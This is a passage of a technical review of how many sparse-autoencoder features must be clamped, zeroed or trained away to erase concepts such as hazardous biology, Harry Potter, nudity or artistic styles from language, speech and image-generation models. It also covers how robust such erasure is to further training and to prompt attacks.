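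Clamping a feature to a negative value can change the model's answer without removing most of the support for the original one. Suppose the model scores answer A 6 points higher than answer C, the feature has a value of 5, and each unit of the feature adds 0.3 to A's lead. Setting the feature to zero reduces A's lead by 1.5 points, to 4.5. Clamping it to −20 subtracts another 6 points, so C leads by 1.5, but the rest of the network still favors A by 4.5 points.

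The edited model's confidence also suggests that it didn't simply lose the relevant knowledge. If it had, it should have been unsure between the four options, but it was as confident in C as it had been in A. The clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orders of the options, and in 2 to 24 orders for other questions and features. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying information, which should lead to guessing, from replacing it with something false, which should lead to a consistent wrong answer. They don't know which is easier or more desirable.

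They conclude that zeroing is ineffective and that negative values are necessary, but they compared the two directly on only one feature and one question in one model. They did not zero hundreds of biology features together, as Aparin and colleagues did with accent features, so zeroing might still work if applied to many more features.

A standard SAE also never produces negative values, because its encoder outputs only zeros and positive numbers. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this forces an SAE to use two features for a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female. Their design keeps the largest values whether they are positive or negative, and in one example a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". When a concept has an opposite, a negative clamp moves the activation towards that opposite, as happened with the gender feature that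 Koriagin and colleagues steered in synthetic speech. Natural selection has no obvious opposite, so a negative clamp may produce an activation that the later layers can't use.

### Choosing ten, twenty or fifty features

To choose several features at once, Farrell and colleagues ran the model on a "forget" text about hazardous biology and a "retain" text from Wikipedia. They measured the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text on which each feature fired. They discarded features that fired on more than a set share of the retain text, such as 1 percent, and from the rest chose those that fired most often on the forget text.

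The retain text largely determines what the method targets for removal. In this invented example, each cell is the percentage of tokens on which a feature fires.

| Feature | Hazardous biology | Wikipedia | Harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and genes | 9 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Spread of viruses | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Commas | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With Wikipedia as the retain text and a threshold of 1 percent, the first feature on the list is for cells and genes, so clamping it would damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. With harmless biology as the retain text, only the virus feature qualifies.

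For Gemma-2-2B, Farrell and colleagues used a public SAE at layer 3, also with about 16,000 features, and clamped 10, 20 or 50 of them at several strengths. They tested the model on the biology questions, on web text, and on history, geography, computer science and ageing questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. When the loss of biology knowledge was similar, clamping 10 features raised prediction error on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference on the MMLU questions.

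Clamping ten features therefore worked best of the three settings tested. This does not show how many features carry the biology knowledge, because clamping each extra feature makes another large change to the model's activations and can do more damage.

Farrell and colleagues also compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains weights in three layers to disrupt activations on the forget text and preserve them on the retain text. For a similar drop in biology accuracy, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more but worsened prediction of web text less. They judged its side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, and concluded that SAE training or the intervention method would have to change considerably. A weaker clamp would do less damage but also suppress less of the knowledge.

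RMU may not remove knowledge cleanly either. After RMU, Gemma-2B chose option A for 62 percent of the questions, compared with 25 percent before.

### Detecting a topic without removing it

Intervening on SAE features can lower a model's biology score in two ways. The features may point in directions that carry the knowledge, so that moving the activations against them suppresses it. Or the features may only detect that the text is about biology and trigger a change to the activations that would disrupt any answer.

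Farrell and colleagues tested whether the directions of the biology features matter, or only their use in deciding when to intervene. They let the biology features trigger the intervention but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B, the random directions removed much less biology knowledge and increased the prediction error more, so the specific directions mattered. In the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked as well as the real ones, which suggests that the biology features there served mainly to detect when to intervene. The two experiments also used different layers, SAEs and methods of choosing features, so the models themselves may not explain the difference.

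A later method deliberately uses features for detection. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used an SAE at layer 7 of the version of Gemma-2-2B without chat training, and chose features with harmless biology as the retain text. Their first variant, Clamp Prime, clamps biology features only when their values exceed a small threshold. The second, Refusal Clamp, checks ten biology features and, if any exceeds 0.05, clamps a different feature, labelled "refusal", to −500.

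They combine removal and side effects in one score. For each test, they calculate how much of the original accuracy above guessing the edited model keeps:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

The score is R on the general questions multiplied by (1 − R) on the biology questions, with R limited to between about 0 and 1. For RMU, R on biology is (0.315 − 0.25) / (0.586 − 0.25) = 0.19. Its general accuracy didn't fall, so its score is 1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.81.

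| Method | Biology accuracy | General accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime, five features, clamped to −300 | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp, ten detectors, clamped to −500 | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.82 |

(The published scores for the two clamping methods are slightly lower than these accuracies imply.)

Refusal Clamp scores highest, by a small margin, but has the lowest general accuracy. The comparison may also favour the clamping methods because RMU used Wikipedia as its retain text. Khoriaty and colleagues expect this to slightly inflate their method's results on subjects close to biology, such as human ageing.

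Refusal Clamp lowers accuracy on biology almost to chance without suppressing any biology feature. It sets a refusal feature to a negative value, which steers the model away from refusal, so if the feature's label is right, the model isn't learning to decline. In a small test with prompts designed to extract an answer, the model produced gibberish. The method therefore seems to detect biology and then disrupt the model, so the number of features it uses, whether one or eleven, is weak evidence of where the knowledge is.

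### Editing the weights

Clamping happens while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used SAE features to change the weights themselves. Their method, PISCES, edits the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer, a component that earlier research had linked to stored facts. The MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

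output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The numbers *a* depend on the input, and the vectors *v* are part of the weights. An SAE trained on these outputs can therefore also split each vector *v* into features.

PISCES first finds a concept's features by checking which words each feature makes more or less likely. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature that raised "Greek", "Greece" and "Greeks", and rejected one that also raised "Italians" and "Egyptians". They looked for such features in every layer, then edited the vectors in which they were strong. They did not set the features to zero. In each edited vector, they replaced the feature's value with

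−μ × (the feature's highest value in any of that layer's vectors)

and tried values of μ from 4 to 50. (They reversed the sign where the feature or vector worked against the concept.) Even the weakest edit was thus four times as large as the feature's highest value, in the opposite direction. They cite Farrell and colleagues among their reasons for using negative values, but did not compare them with zero.

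The experiment covered eleven concepts, with 50 open questions on each. The table shows six of the concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy is a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy, and the last column shows accuracy after further training on related text.

| Concept | Features | Accuracy on the concept | Accuracy on similar topics | Concept accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
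| Ancient Rome | 4 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 40.5 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 31.8 |
| Pornography | 5 | 40.0 | 95.6 | 53.3 |
| Uranium | 7 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 42.1 |
| Baseball | 13 | 13.6 | 94.4 | 77.2 |
| Guns | 17 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 |

The number of features removed, which ranged from 4 to 17, doesn't predict how well the edit works. Removing five was enough for Harry Potter but left 40 percent of the accuracy on pornography. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that concepts whose features matched them closely tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.72. The correlation disappears without pornography and uranium, two concepts for which none of the chosen features matched. The uranium features, for example, responded to nuclear topics in general. Removing more features also tended to reduce the model's general knowledge more, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to reconstruction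 errors adding up over more edits.

After editing, Gemma-2-2B kept an average of 14.3 percent of its accuracy on questions about the concepts, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B kept 7.7 percent. But the questions were open-ended, so a model could fail them even if it still recognised the answer.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested this on eight concepts. Suslik and Geva had also worked on PISCES. The table gives accuracy in percent.

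| Model and type of question | Before PISCES | After PISCES |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, open | 62.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 74.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open | 74.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 86.2 | 51.5 |

On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, Gemma-2-2B kept about 72 percent of its advantage over guessing after the edit and Llama-3.1-8B kept about 43 percent, even though the researchers had tuned PISCES on multiple-choice questions. The edited models rarely produced the answer to an open question but often picked it from a list of options. Testing with open questions alone would have made the concepts look almost erased.

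### When three or four features change nothing

A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. Suslik and colleagues suspected that embeddings also store knowledge about a concept, so methods that edit only the MLPs would leave that knowledge in place. Their method, EMBER, uses matrix factorisation to find directions that small groups of tokens share, such as the names in Harry Potter, and subtracts the directions related to the concept from those tokens' embeddings.

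Finding the directions with SAEs gave much worse results than EMBER. The researchers scored each edit on how much of the concept it removed and how much else it preserved, with higher scores being better. SAEs trained directly on the embeddings scored 0.41 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.72 for EMBER. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAEs scored 0.25 and EMBER scored 0.79. For Harry Potter and baseball in Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE yielded three or four features per concept, and removing them at any strength the researchers tried left accuracy on the concept unchanged.

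A larger dictionary of 32,768 features produced three to five times as many candidates but didn't improve erasure. The number of edited tokens doesn't explain the failure either, because the SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B's embeddings changed 54 tokens per concept, close to EMBER's 60. Suslik and colleagues conclude that the SAE directions captured only part of what each embedding stores about the concept.

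This result applies less directly to SAEs trained on ordinary activations, which learn from many varied examples instead of a single fixed embedding per token. But a public SAE of this kind also did badly on the embeddings. It had usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it had features for magic and witchcraft but none for names such as Hogwarts and Dumbledore.

PISCES erased most of Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B's open answers by editing five features, while editing a similar number here erased nothing. The two experiments edited different parts of different models, and PISCES pushed its features far below zero. When only a few features are found for a concept, the SAE may have concentrated the concept in them or captured only a fraction of it. To find out which, researchers have to test what the model still knows after the edit.

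### Whether the knowledge returns

Several of these studies also checked whether the knowledge was gone or only hard to reach. They trained the edited model a little more on text about the concept, after removing sentences that might contain the answers to the test questions. If the model then answered those questions correctly, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

With PISCES, accuracy on open questions recovered from 14.3 to 51.5 percent of its original level in Gemma-2-2B, and from 7.7 to 65.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. It ended higher with RMU and another fine-tuning method, at 79 to 103 percent.

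Suslik and colleagues ran a similar check with multiple-choice questions on 18 concepts. One method they tested, from *CRISP* (2025), finds SAE features that fire on text about the concept but not on neutral text, then fine-tunes the model to suppress them. The table gives accuracy right after removal and after the further training.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43 → 56 | 23 → 70 |
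| RMU and EMBER | 30 → 47 | 22 → 47 |
| CRISP | 33 → 55 | 37 → 76 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 29 → 42 | 27 → 52 |
| Matrix factorisation in both MLPs and embeddings | 38 → 44 | 29 → 35 |
| No removal | 73 | 84 |

After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly below chance, but further training brought its accuracy back up to 70 percent. Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP lowered the accuracy that both models reached after further training. The models regained the least accuracy, 6 points each, after the method that used matrix factorisation in both MLPs and embeddings. Some of the regained accuracy might come from related facts in the new text that help the model work out an answer. A fairer control would give the same training to a model that had never learned about the concept.

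Attempts to recover the knowledge through prompts alone have produced little evidence about whether it was removed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such prompts hardly affected the removal methods they tested, including RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues consider their own test too weak because it also failed against RMU, and other researchers had defeated established removal methods with more computing power.

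### Why the counts for text and audio don't match

Aparin and colleagues write that erasing speech concepts takes hundreds to thousands of features, whereas text-based SAEs can remove "abstract notions like gender or occupation" with only tens. They cite Farrell and colleagues for the smaller figure, but that study used biology questions. Other researchers have removed gender and profession cues from classifiers that read a language model's activations. The experiments also differ in almost everything that affects how many features are needed.

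| | Spoken "A" | Accent | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 6,144 | 6,144 | About 16,000 |
| Edit | Set to zero | Set to zero | Clamp to a negative value |
| Test | Retrained probe on feature values | Retrained probe on decoded activations | The model's own answers |
| How researchers set the number | Removed features until the probe nearly failed | Removed features until the probe failed | Tried 10, 20 and 50 |
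| Features | 1,152 | About 2,000 | 10 to 20 |

Each difference in the edit and the test tends to lower the feature count for text. Clamping features to a strongly negative value can make up for features the researcher missed, and a model's answer can change as soon as a wrong option scores higher than the right one. If researchers zeroed ten biology features in Gemma-2-2B, a retrained probe would probably still detect biology text.

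Changing a modest number of features can alter a speech network's behaviour too. Aparin and colleagues shifted 100 features in Whisper by a fixed amount to stop it from detecting speech in recordings that contained none. False detections fell by about 70 percent, and the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. They did not use a retrained probe to test whether Whisper still encoded whatever had triggered the false detections, so it may have.

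They attribute the large audio counts to greater redundancy and to speech information being spread over many features. This may be true, but the comparison with text is not evidence for it. A fair test would apply the same edit and the same retrained probe to audio and text networks, with dictionaries of similar size relative to the activations.

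## How many features hold an object or a style in an image generator?

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a scoring rule to pick two features for nudity, two for Van Gogh's style, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. They then checked whether suppressing these features changed the pictures. The counts are much smaller than the 1,152 features for the spoken letter "A" or the 2,000 for accent, but they can't be compared with those numbers because the researchers didn't measure how many features they had to delete before a retrained probe failed.

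### Where the SAE goes

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps. In training, researchers mix a compressed image z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here α_t and σ_t set the proportions at step *t*. A network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the step and a text description. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, and the denoiser removes some of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the result into a full-size image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two older open models, typically take about 50 steps, while the newer SDXL-Turbo takes one to four.

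Researchers usually attach the SAE to one of the denoiser's cross-attention blocks, where each patch of the image takes in information from the words of the prompt. An activation is the list of numbers for one patch at one step, so a block with a 16 by 16 grid of patches produces 12,800 activations over 50 steps. Because a feature can fire on some patches and not others, its values also show where in the image the SAE detects a concept.

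The choice of block matters. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on four blocks of SDXL-Turbo and found that down.2.1 mostly controls the composition of the picture and up.0.1 mostly controls its colour and style.

### How SAeUron selects and suppresses features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, attached an SAE to a cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion and suppressed a concept's features while the model generated a picture. To find those features, they compared pictures with and without the concept at each denoising step. The score of feature *n* at step *t* is

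score(n, t) = μ(n, t, with) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, with) − μ(n, t, without) / Σⱼ μ(j, t, without)

where μ is a feature's average value and each sum runs over all the features in the dictionary. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activity, so the score is the rise in that share when the concept is present. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to each sum to avoid dividing by zero.)

In this invented example, the dictionary has four features and the concept is horses.

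| Feature | Mean, horses | Mean, other pictures | Share, horses | Share, other pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's body | 0.80 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Grass | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Hoof texture | 0.02 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Plain background | 2.58 | 2.70 | 0.645 | 0.900 | −0.255 |

The hoof feature fires only on horses, but it ranks below the grass feature because it fires weakly. The score favours features with a large effect on the activation. This is useful for changing a picture but less so for removing every trace of a concept, because a retrained probe could still detect horses from the hoof feature.

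The score ranks the features without saying how many to suppress. The experimenter sets that number, and also chooses a negative multiplier γ for each concept. On patches where a selected feature's value *z* is above its overall average, the method replaces *z* with

z′ = γ × μ(n, t, with) × z

If γ is −10 and the horse feature has a value of 2, the new value is −10 × 0.8 × 2 = −16. This edit subtracts 18 times the feature's direction from the activation, whereas setting the feature to zero would subtract only 2 times that direction. Cywiński and Deja tried seven multipliers from −1 to −30 for each concept. As with clamping in language models, a stronger edit can make up for features the experimenter did not select, so the number of selected features may understate how many carry the concept.

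The decoder's output then replaces the original activation, so the reconstruction error is lost.

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 artistic styles, and reported the best results of any method at the time. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) reported weaker results for objects than for styles. They compared it on objects with methods including ESD, which fine-tunes the model away from a concept, and SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the concept. The numbers are percentages of images.

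| Method | Target object no longer recognised | Other objects still recognised | Styles still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| ESD | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

SAeUron preserves much more than ESD but less than SalUn, which removes objects about equally well without an SAE. Cassano and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained without labels can leave an object spread over many features. Two later designs change the training to address this. *SAEmnesia* (2025) ties each concept to one feature. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept keep several features but separates them from those of other concepts.

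### Two features for nudity and nine for a parachute

Xiahou and colleagues used Surkov and colleagues' public SAEs, which also work on SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL-Turbo derives. Their score was almost identical to SAeUron's. For each concept, they used 50 prompts generated with ChatGPT, chose the block containing the highest-scoring feature, and kept every feature in that block with at least 20 percent of that top score. The table gives the number of features selected and the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept after the edit.

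| Concept | Features, SDXL-Turbo | Removed, one step | Removed, four steps | Features, SDXL | Removed, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 2 | 99.2 |
| Van Gogh | 2 | 95.9 | 62.5 | 5 | 93.6 |
| Church | 8 | 84.4 | 70.4 | 7 | 64.0 |
| Parachute | 9 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 9 | 100.0 |

Nudity, churches and parachutes all scored highest in the composition block, and Van Gogh in the block for colour and style. Xiahou and colleagues speculate that churches need more features because they have several distinct parts, such as spires and walls. The SAEs may also have seen too few churches in training to form a concentrated feature. In a preliminary test that supports a real difference between the concepts, suppressing feature 4913 alone removed nudity from the example pictures, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features left the church in place.

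Parachutes were the hardest of the four concepts to remove from SDXL-Turbo, and the authors take this as a sign that the SAE separates them less cleanly. But on SDXL, nine features were enough to remove parachutes from every test image, and eight of the nine were the same as on SDXL-Turbo, so the feature count can't explain both results. Churches, with seven features, were the hardest concept to remove from SDXL.

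Before the edit, the classifier failed to find Van Gogh's style in 57.7 percent of the one-step pictures that SDXL-Turbo made from Van Gogh prompts. Much of the 95.9 percent was therefore not due to the edit.

The 20 percent rule also affects the counts. Suppose a concept has eleven features, ten of which score 0.015. If the eleventh scores 0.10, the cutoff is 0.02 and the rule selects only that feature. If it scores 0.02, the cutoff is 0.004 and the rule selects all eleven. The count of two for nudity may therefore mean that one feature is much stronger than the rest. The rule also ignores any features for the concept in the other three blocks.

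Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, used a different selection rule and got a different number of features for nudity. They trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored each feature by its average value multiplied by the share of denoising steps at which it was among the most active. They kept features that scored high on prompts with the concept and low on matching prompts without it. In one experiment they set six nudity features to zero, in groups, and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found in images generated from 4,703 prompts.

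| Features set to zero | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two linked to armpits | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One linked to the belly | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three linked to breasts | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Zeroing was enough here but not in Farrell and colleagues' test of one feature in a language model, perhaps because what a picture shows is easier to remove than a fact stored in the weights.

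Jiang and colleagues conclude that each group of features controls its own attribute. The single belly feature fits this fairly well, but zeroing the three breast features also cut armpit detections by two thirds and belly detections by more than half. Either the features overlap or zeroing them makes the model draw clothes, which cover several body parts at once.

Cassano and colleagues report that with SAEmnesia's SAE, which is trained to concentrate concepts, suppressing one feature cut detections on the same prompts from 743 to 47, and suppressing a second cut them to 9. They counted more detections in the unedited model than Jiang and colleagues did, so the totals aren't directly comparable. For nudity alone, researchers have used one, two and six features, depending on the SAE and the rule.

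Some counts in this field are of network components rather than features. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, locate concepts in "Unit Neurons", their term for whole linear modules of the network. A module that turns 1,280 numbers into another 1,280 has more than 1.6 million weights and can affect every feature in an SAE, so a count of Unit Neurons can't be compared with a count of features.

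### Features that detect an object but damage the picture

Suppressing a few features can remove an object and ruin the picture at the same time. Cassano and colleagues tested this with four SAE methods. They ran SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, and Surkov and colleagues' SAE on SDXL-Turbo. SAEmnesia and G-SAE use concept labels in training.

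They generated one picture for each object, with and without the edit, and compared the activations on patches where the SAE detected the object. With the median multiplier, many numbers in the edited activations fell outside the range the original model produced. They also compared the length of each activation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The original lengths clustered around 100, while some edited activations reached 1,000. The later layers of the denoiser were not trained on such activations.

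They then used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to flag pictures with artefacts, such as a grey patch that breaks the style or a ghostly outline on a flat background. It flagged 1 to 2 percent of pictures generated without an edit. The table gives the percentages for the four edits.

| Method | Numbers outside the original range | Activations of abnormal length | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
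| SAeUron | 27.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| SAE on SDXL-Turbo | 83.7 | 100 | 61.0 |

(For SDXL-Turbo, Cassano and colleagues also describe the share outside the range as half, so that figure is uncertain.)

The automatic labels may undercount artefacts. On a smaller set of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 human annotators found artefacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures, while Qwen2-VL-7B found them in 39.5 percent.

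Artefacts make the removal scores harder to interpret. UnlearnCanvas counts an object as removed when a classifier fails to recognise it, so if the object is a horse, a grey blob counts just as a clean picture without a horse does. An edit can also damage a picture without removing the object. On SDXL-Turbo, 61 percent of the pictures had artefacts, but the classifier failed to recognise the target object in only 14 percent.

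Xiahou and colleagues got a similar result when they ran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It removed the four concepts they tested from 97.4 percent of images on average. They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images and is near zero when they are alike. On prompts unrelated to the removed concept, SAeUron's images had an average FID of 267 from the original model's, compared with 82 for their own method. However, they were testing a rival method and may not have found its best settings.

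To check whether the problem lay in the SAE or the edit, Cassano and colleagues used the same features only as detectors. Wherever a feature fired above its average, they replaced the whole activation of that patch and the patches next to it with the activation of a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the same image. The results for objects are again percentages of images.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Artefacts |
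|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, negative multiplier | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia, negative multiplier | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE, negative multiplier | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 22.5 |

Replacing patches removed nearly as many objects with SAeUron and SAEmnesia, and more with G-SAE, while leaving far fewer artefacts. The reduction in artefacts varied by object. With SAeUron's features, the share of pictures with artefacts fell from 98 to 4 percent when removing birds, but only from 57 to 53 percent for dogs, and it stayed at 31 percent for humans.

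SAeUron's edit also drops the reconstruction error, and patch replacement does not, so the comparison changes two things at once. The lost error is probably not the main cause of the artefacts, because the G-SAE and SDXL-Turbo edits keep the error by adding a fixed vector to the original activation, and they still produced artefacts in 43 and 61 percent of pictures respectively.

Replacing a patch's whole activation also replaces features that nobody has linked to the object, so it can remove the object even when the list of the object's features is incomplete. The number of features the method uses to detect the object is therefore weak evidence of how many features represent it.

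The detectors also miss part of the object. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches where SAeUron's features fired, and not the neighbouring ones, removal fell from 85.4 to 49.1 percent. They attribute this to information about an object spreading into nearby patches. With G-SAE, removal was 93.3 percent when only the detected patches were replaced, so how much a detector misses depends on the SAE.

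### Training the removal into the weights

An edit made during generation is easy to switch off, as clamping is in a language model. It also slows generation. The SAeUron paper reports about 10 percent more generation time, but Xiahou and colleagues measured a 73 percent increase on SDXL-Turbo. Xiahou's and Jiang's groups instead use SAE features to decide how to retrain the model, then discard the SAE.

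Xiahou and colleagues edit the features once, on a small set of prompts. They multiply the top feature's value by a negative number, −5 to −9 on SDXL-Turbo, and the other selected features' values by smaller negative numbers in proportion to their scores. They decode the result to get a target output for the block, then fine-tune the block to produce that target on prompts with the concept and its original output on other prompts. The figures in their table for the four concepts come from the fine-tuned models. When the method removes nudity, it sometimes deletes the whole person, which they attribute partly to the strength of the edit and partly to not specifying a replacement.

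Jiang and colleagues avoid negative values. Their training loss has two parts:

L = L_erase + λ L_pres

L_erase is the average squared value of the selected features on prompts that contain the concept, so training pushes those features towards zero. L_pres is the average squared difference between every other feature's value in the edited model and in the original. Image quality collapsed when λ was set to zero, which suggests that suppressing only the selected features also disturbs many others.

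The final model reduced detections of exposed body parts from 582 to 6 on the 4,703 prompts. A classifier's detection rate fell from 94.8 percent to zero for Snoopy and from 95.0 to 13.7 percent for Van Gogh. In both cases, recognition of concepts meant to stay was slightly higher than in the original model.

The loss measures the concept only through the SAE, so a model could satisfy it by representing the concept in a direction that the SAE detects weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore tested whether specially designed prompts could bring nudity back. One attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, adjusts a few words at the start of the prompt until the unwanted content appears. It succeeded 98.3 percent of the time on the original model and 16.1 percent on the edited one.

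Under the same kind of attack, SAeUron does much worse on objects. Cassano and colleagues found that the share of pictures in which a classifier failed to recognise the target fell from 83.7 to 34.2 percent. Replacing patches did not help, as the share still fell from 84.6 to 28.3 percent. Cywiński and Deja describe SAeUron as robust to such attacks, so the result may depend on the concept or the attack settings.

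### Bringing an erased concept back

An image generator may stop drawing a concept only because it no longer activates that concept, while the layers that could draw it still work. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 13 concepts and six erasure methods. All six methods change the model's weights without using SAEs, so the results don't directly test SAeUron or PEAK.

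The researchers ran the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. They used SAEs trained only on the original model so that they could compare the two models' activations feature by feature. For each feature, they calculated the contrast, which is how much its value differed between the two prompts. They ranked a feature higher if its contrast was large and consistent in the original model and had shrunk in the edited one. If the contrast fell from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, it had lost 80 percent, and the feature's score was 0.8 times what it would have been if the contrast had vanished.

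They took the top ten features at each of three blocks and added their directions to the edited model's activations, in proportion to the original contrasts. Because they kept the SAE's reconstruction error, this is equivalent to adding the same vector to every activation in a block. As a control, they did the same with random features. They counted a concept as recovered if the share of test images in which a detector found it was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the control and the difference was statistically significant.

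Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough usable images. Shi and colleagues ran each one twice, with two ways of choosing the blocks, and recovered 22 with one and 37 with the other. Taking the better run for each gives 40. The table breaks these down by kind of concept. For the block choice that did better, it also gives the average share of test images in which the detector found the concept, compared with adding a single dense direction. (That direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which isn't limited to a few features.)

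| Kind of concept | Recovered, better of two runs | 30 SAE features | Dense direction | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had reused some test scenes and adjusted the method after seeing test results. They then kept the method fixed and generated new images for one case, in which a method called UCE had erased cats. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. This is below their threshold for recovery and far below the 76 percent they had found earlier for the same case. In a separate comparison on this case, 30 features chosen with SAeUron's score recovered cats in 21 of 48 images,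 compared with 8 for the features Shi and colleagues chose.

The detector can also give false positives on fragments such as cat fur without a cat. In a sample from the cat case, three people judged that 10 of 20 images showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

These recoveries don't prove that the edited model still stored the concept, because the added directions come from the original model and can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The later layers can evidently still draw a bicycle or a cat when they receive the right activation, but the edit may have removed the model's ability to produce that activation from the prompt. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information survived.

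Styles seem to be spread over more features than objects. The top 30 features were usually enough to bring back an object, but the only style they recovered was Seurat's, and the detector may have been responding to pointillism in general. Adding the dense direction brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. This suggests that much of what makes a picture look like a Van Gogh lies outside the top 30 features, although Xiahou and colleagues selected only two for his style on SDXL-Turbo. The models and SAEs differ, but the two results are compatible, because weakening two strong features can be enough to stop a classifier from recognising a style even if restoring it takes many more.

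## What else breaks when features are removed?

Removing features can damage a network in four ways, each with its own remedy. Inserting the SAE changes the activations before anyone edits a feature. A removed feature may serve several concepts. Some concepts often occur together, so a search for one also finds features for the other. A strong edit can produce activations unlike those the later layers received in training. The damage to other vowels in HuBERT, to answers to unrelated questions in Gemma and to pictures in Stable Diffusion could have come from any combination of these causes.

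### Inserting the SAE

Aparin and colleagues found that an unedited SAE barely affected Whisper-small's transcription of English. It greatly lowered the rate of false speech detections on WHAM, a collection of noise recordings, but by only two or three points on two other collections, Musan and FSD50K.

Transcription errors increase more in other models and languages. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, a follow-up by part of the same team, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) inserted SAEs into the small and large-v3 versions of Whisper. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese, without an SAE and with an unedited one, averaged over the encoder's layers.

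| Test speech | Small, no SAE | Small, SAE | Large-v3, no SAE | Large-v3, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, LibriSpeech clean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| English, LibriSpeech other | 10.3 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
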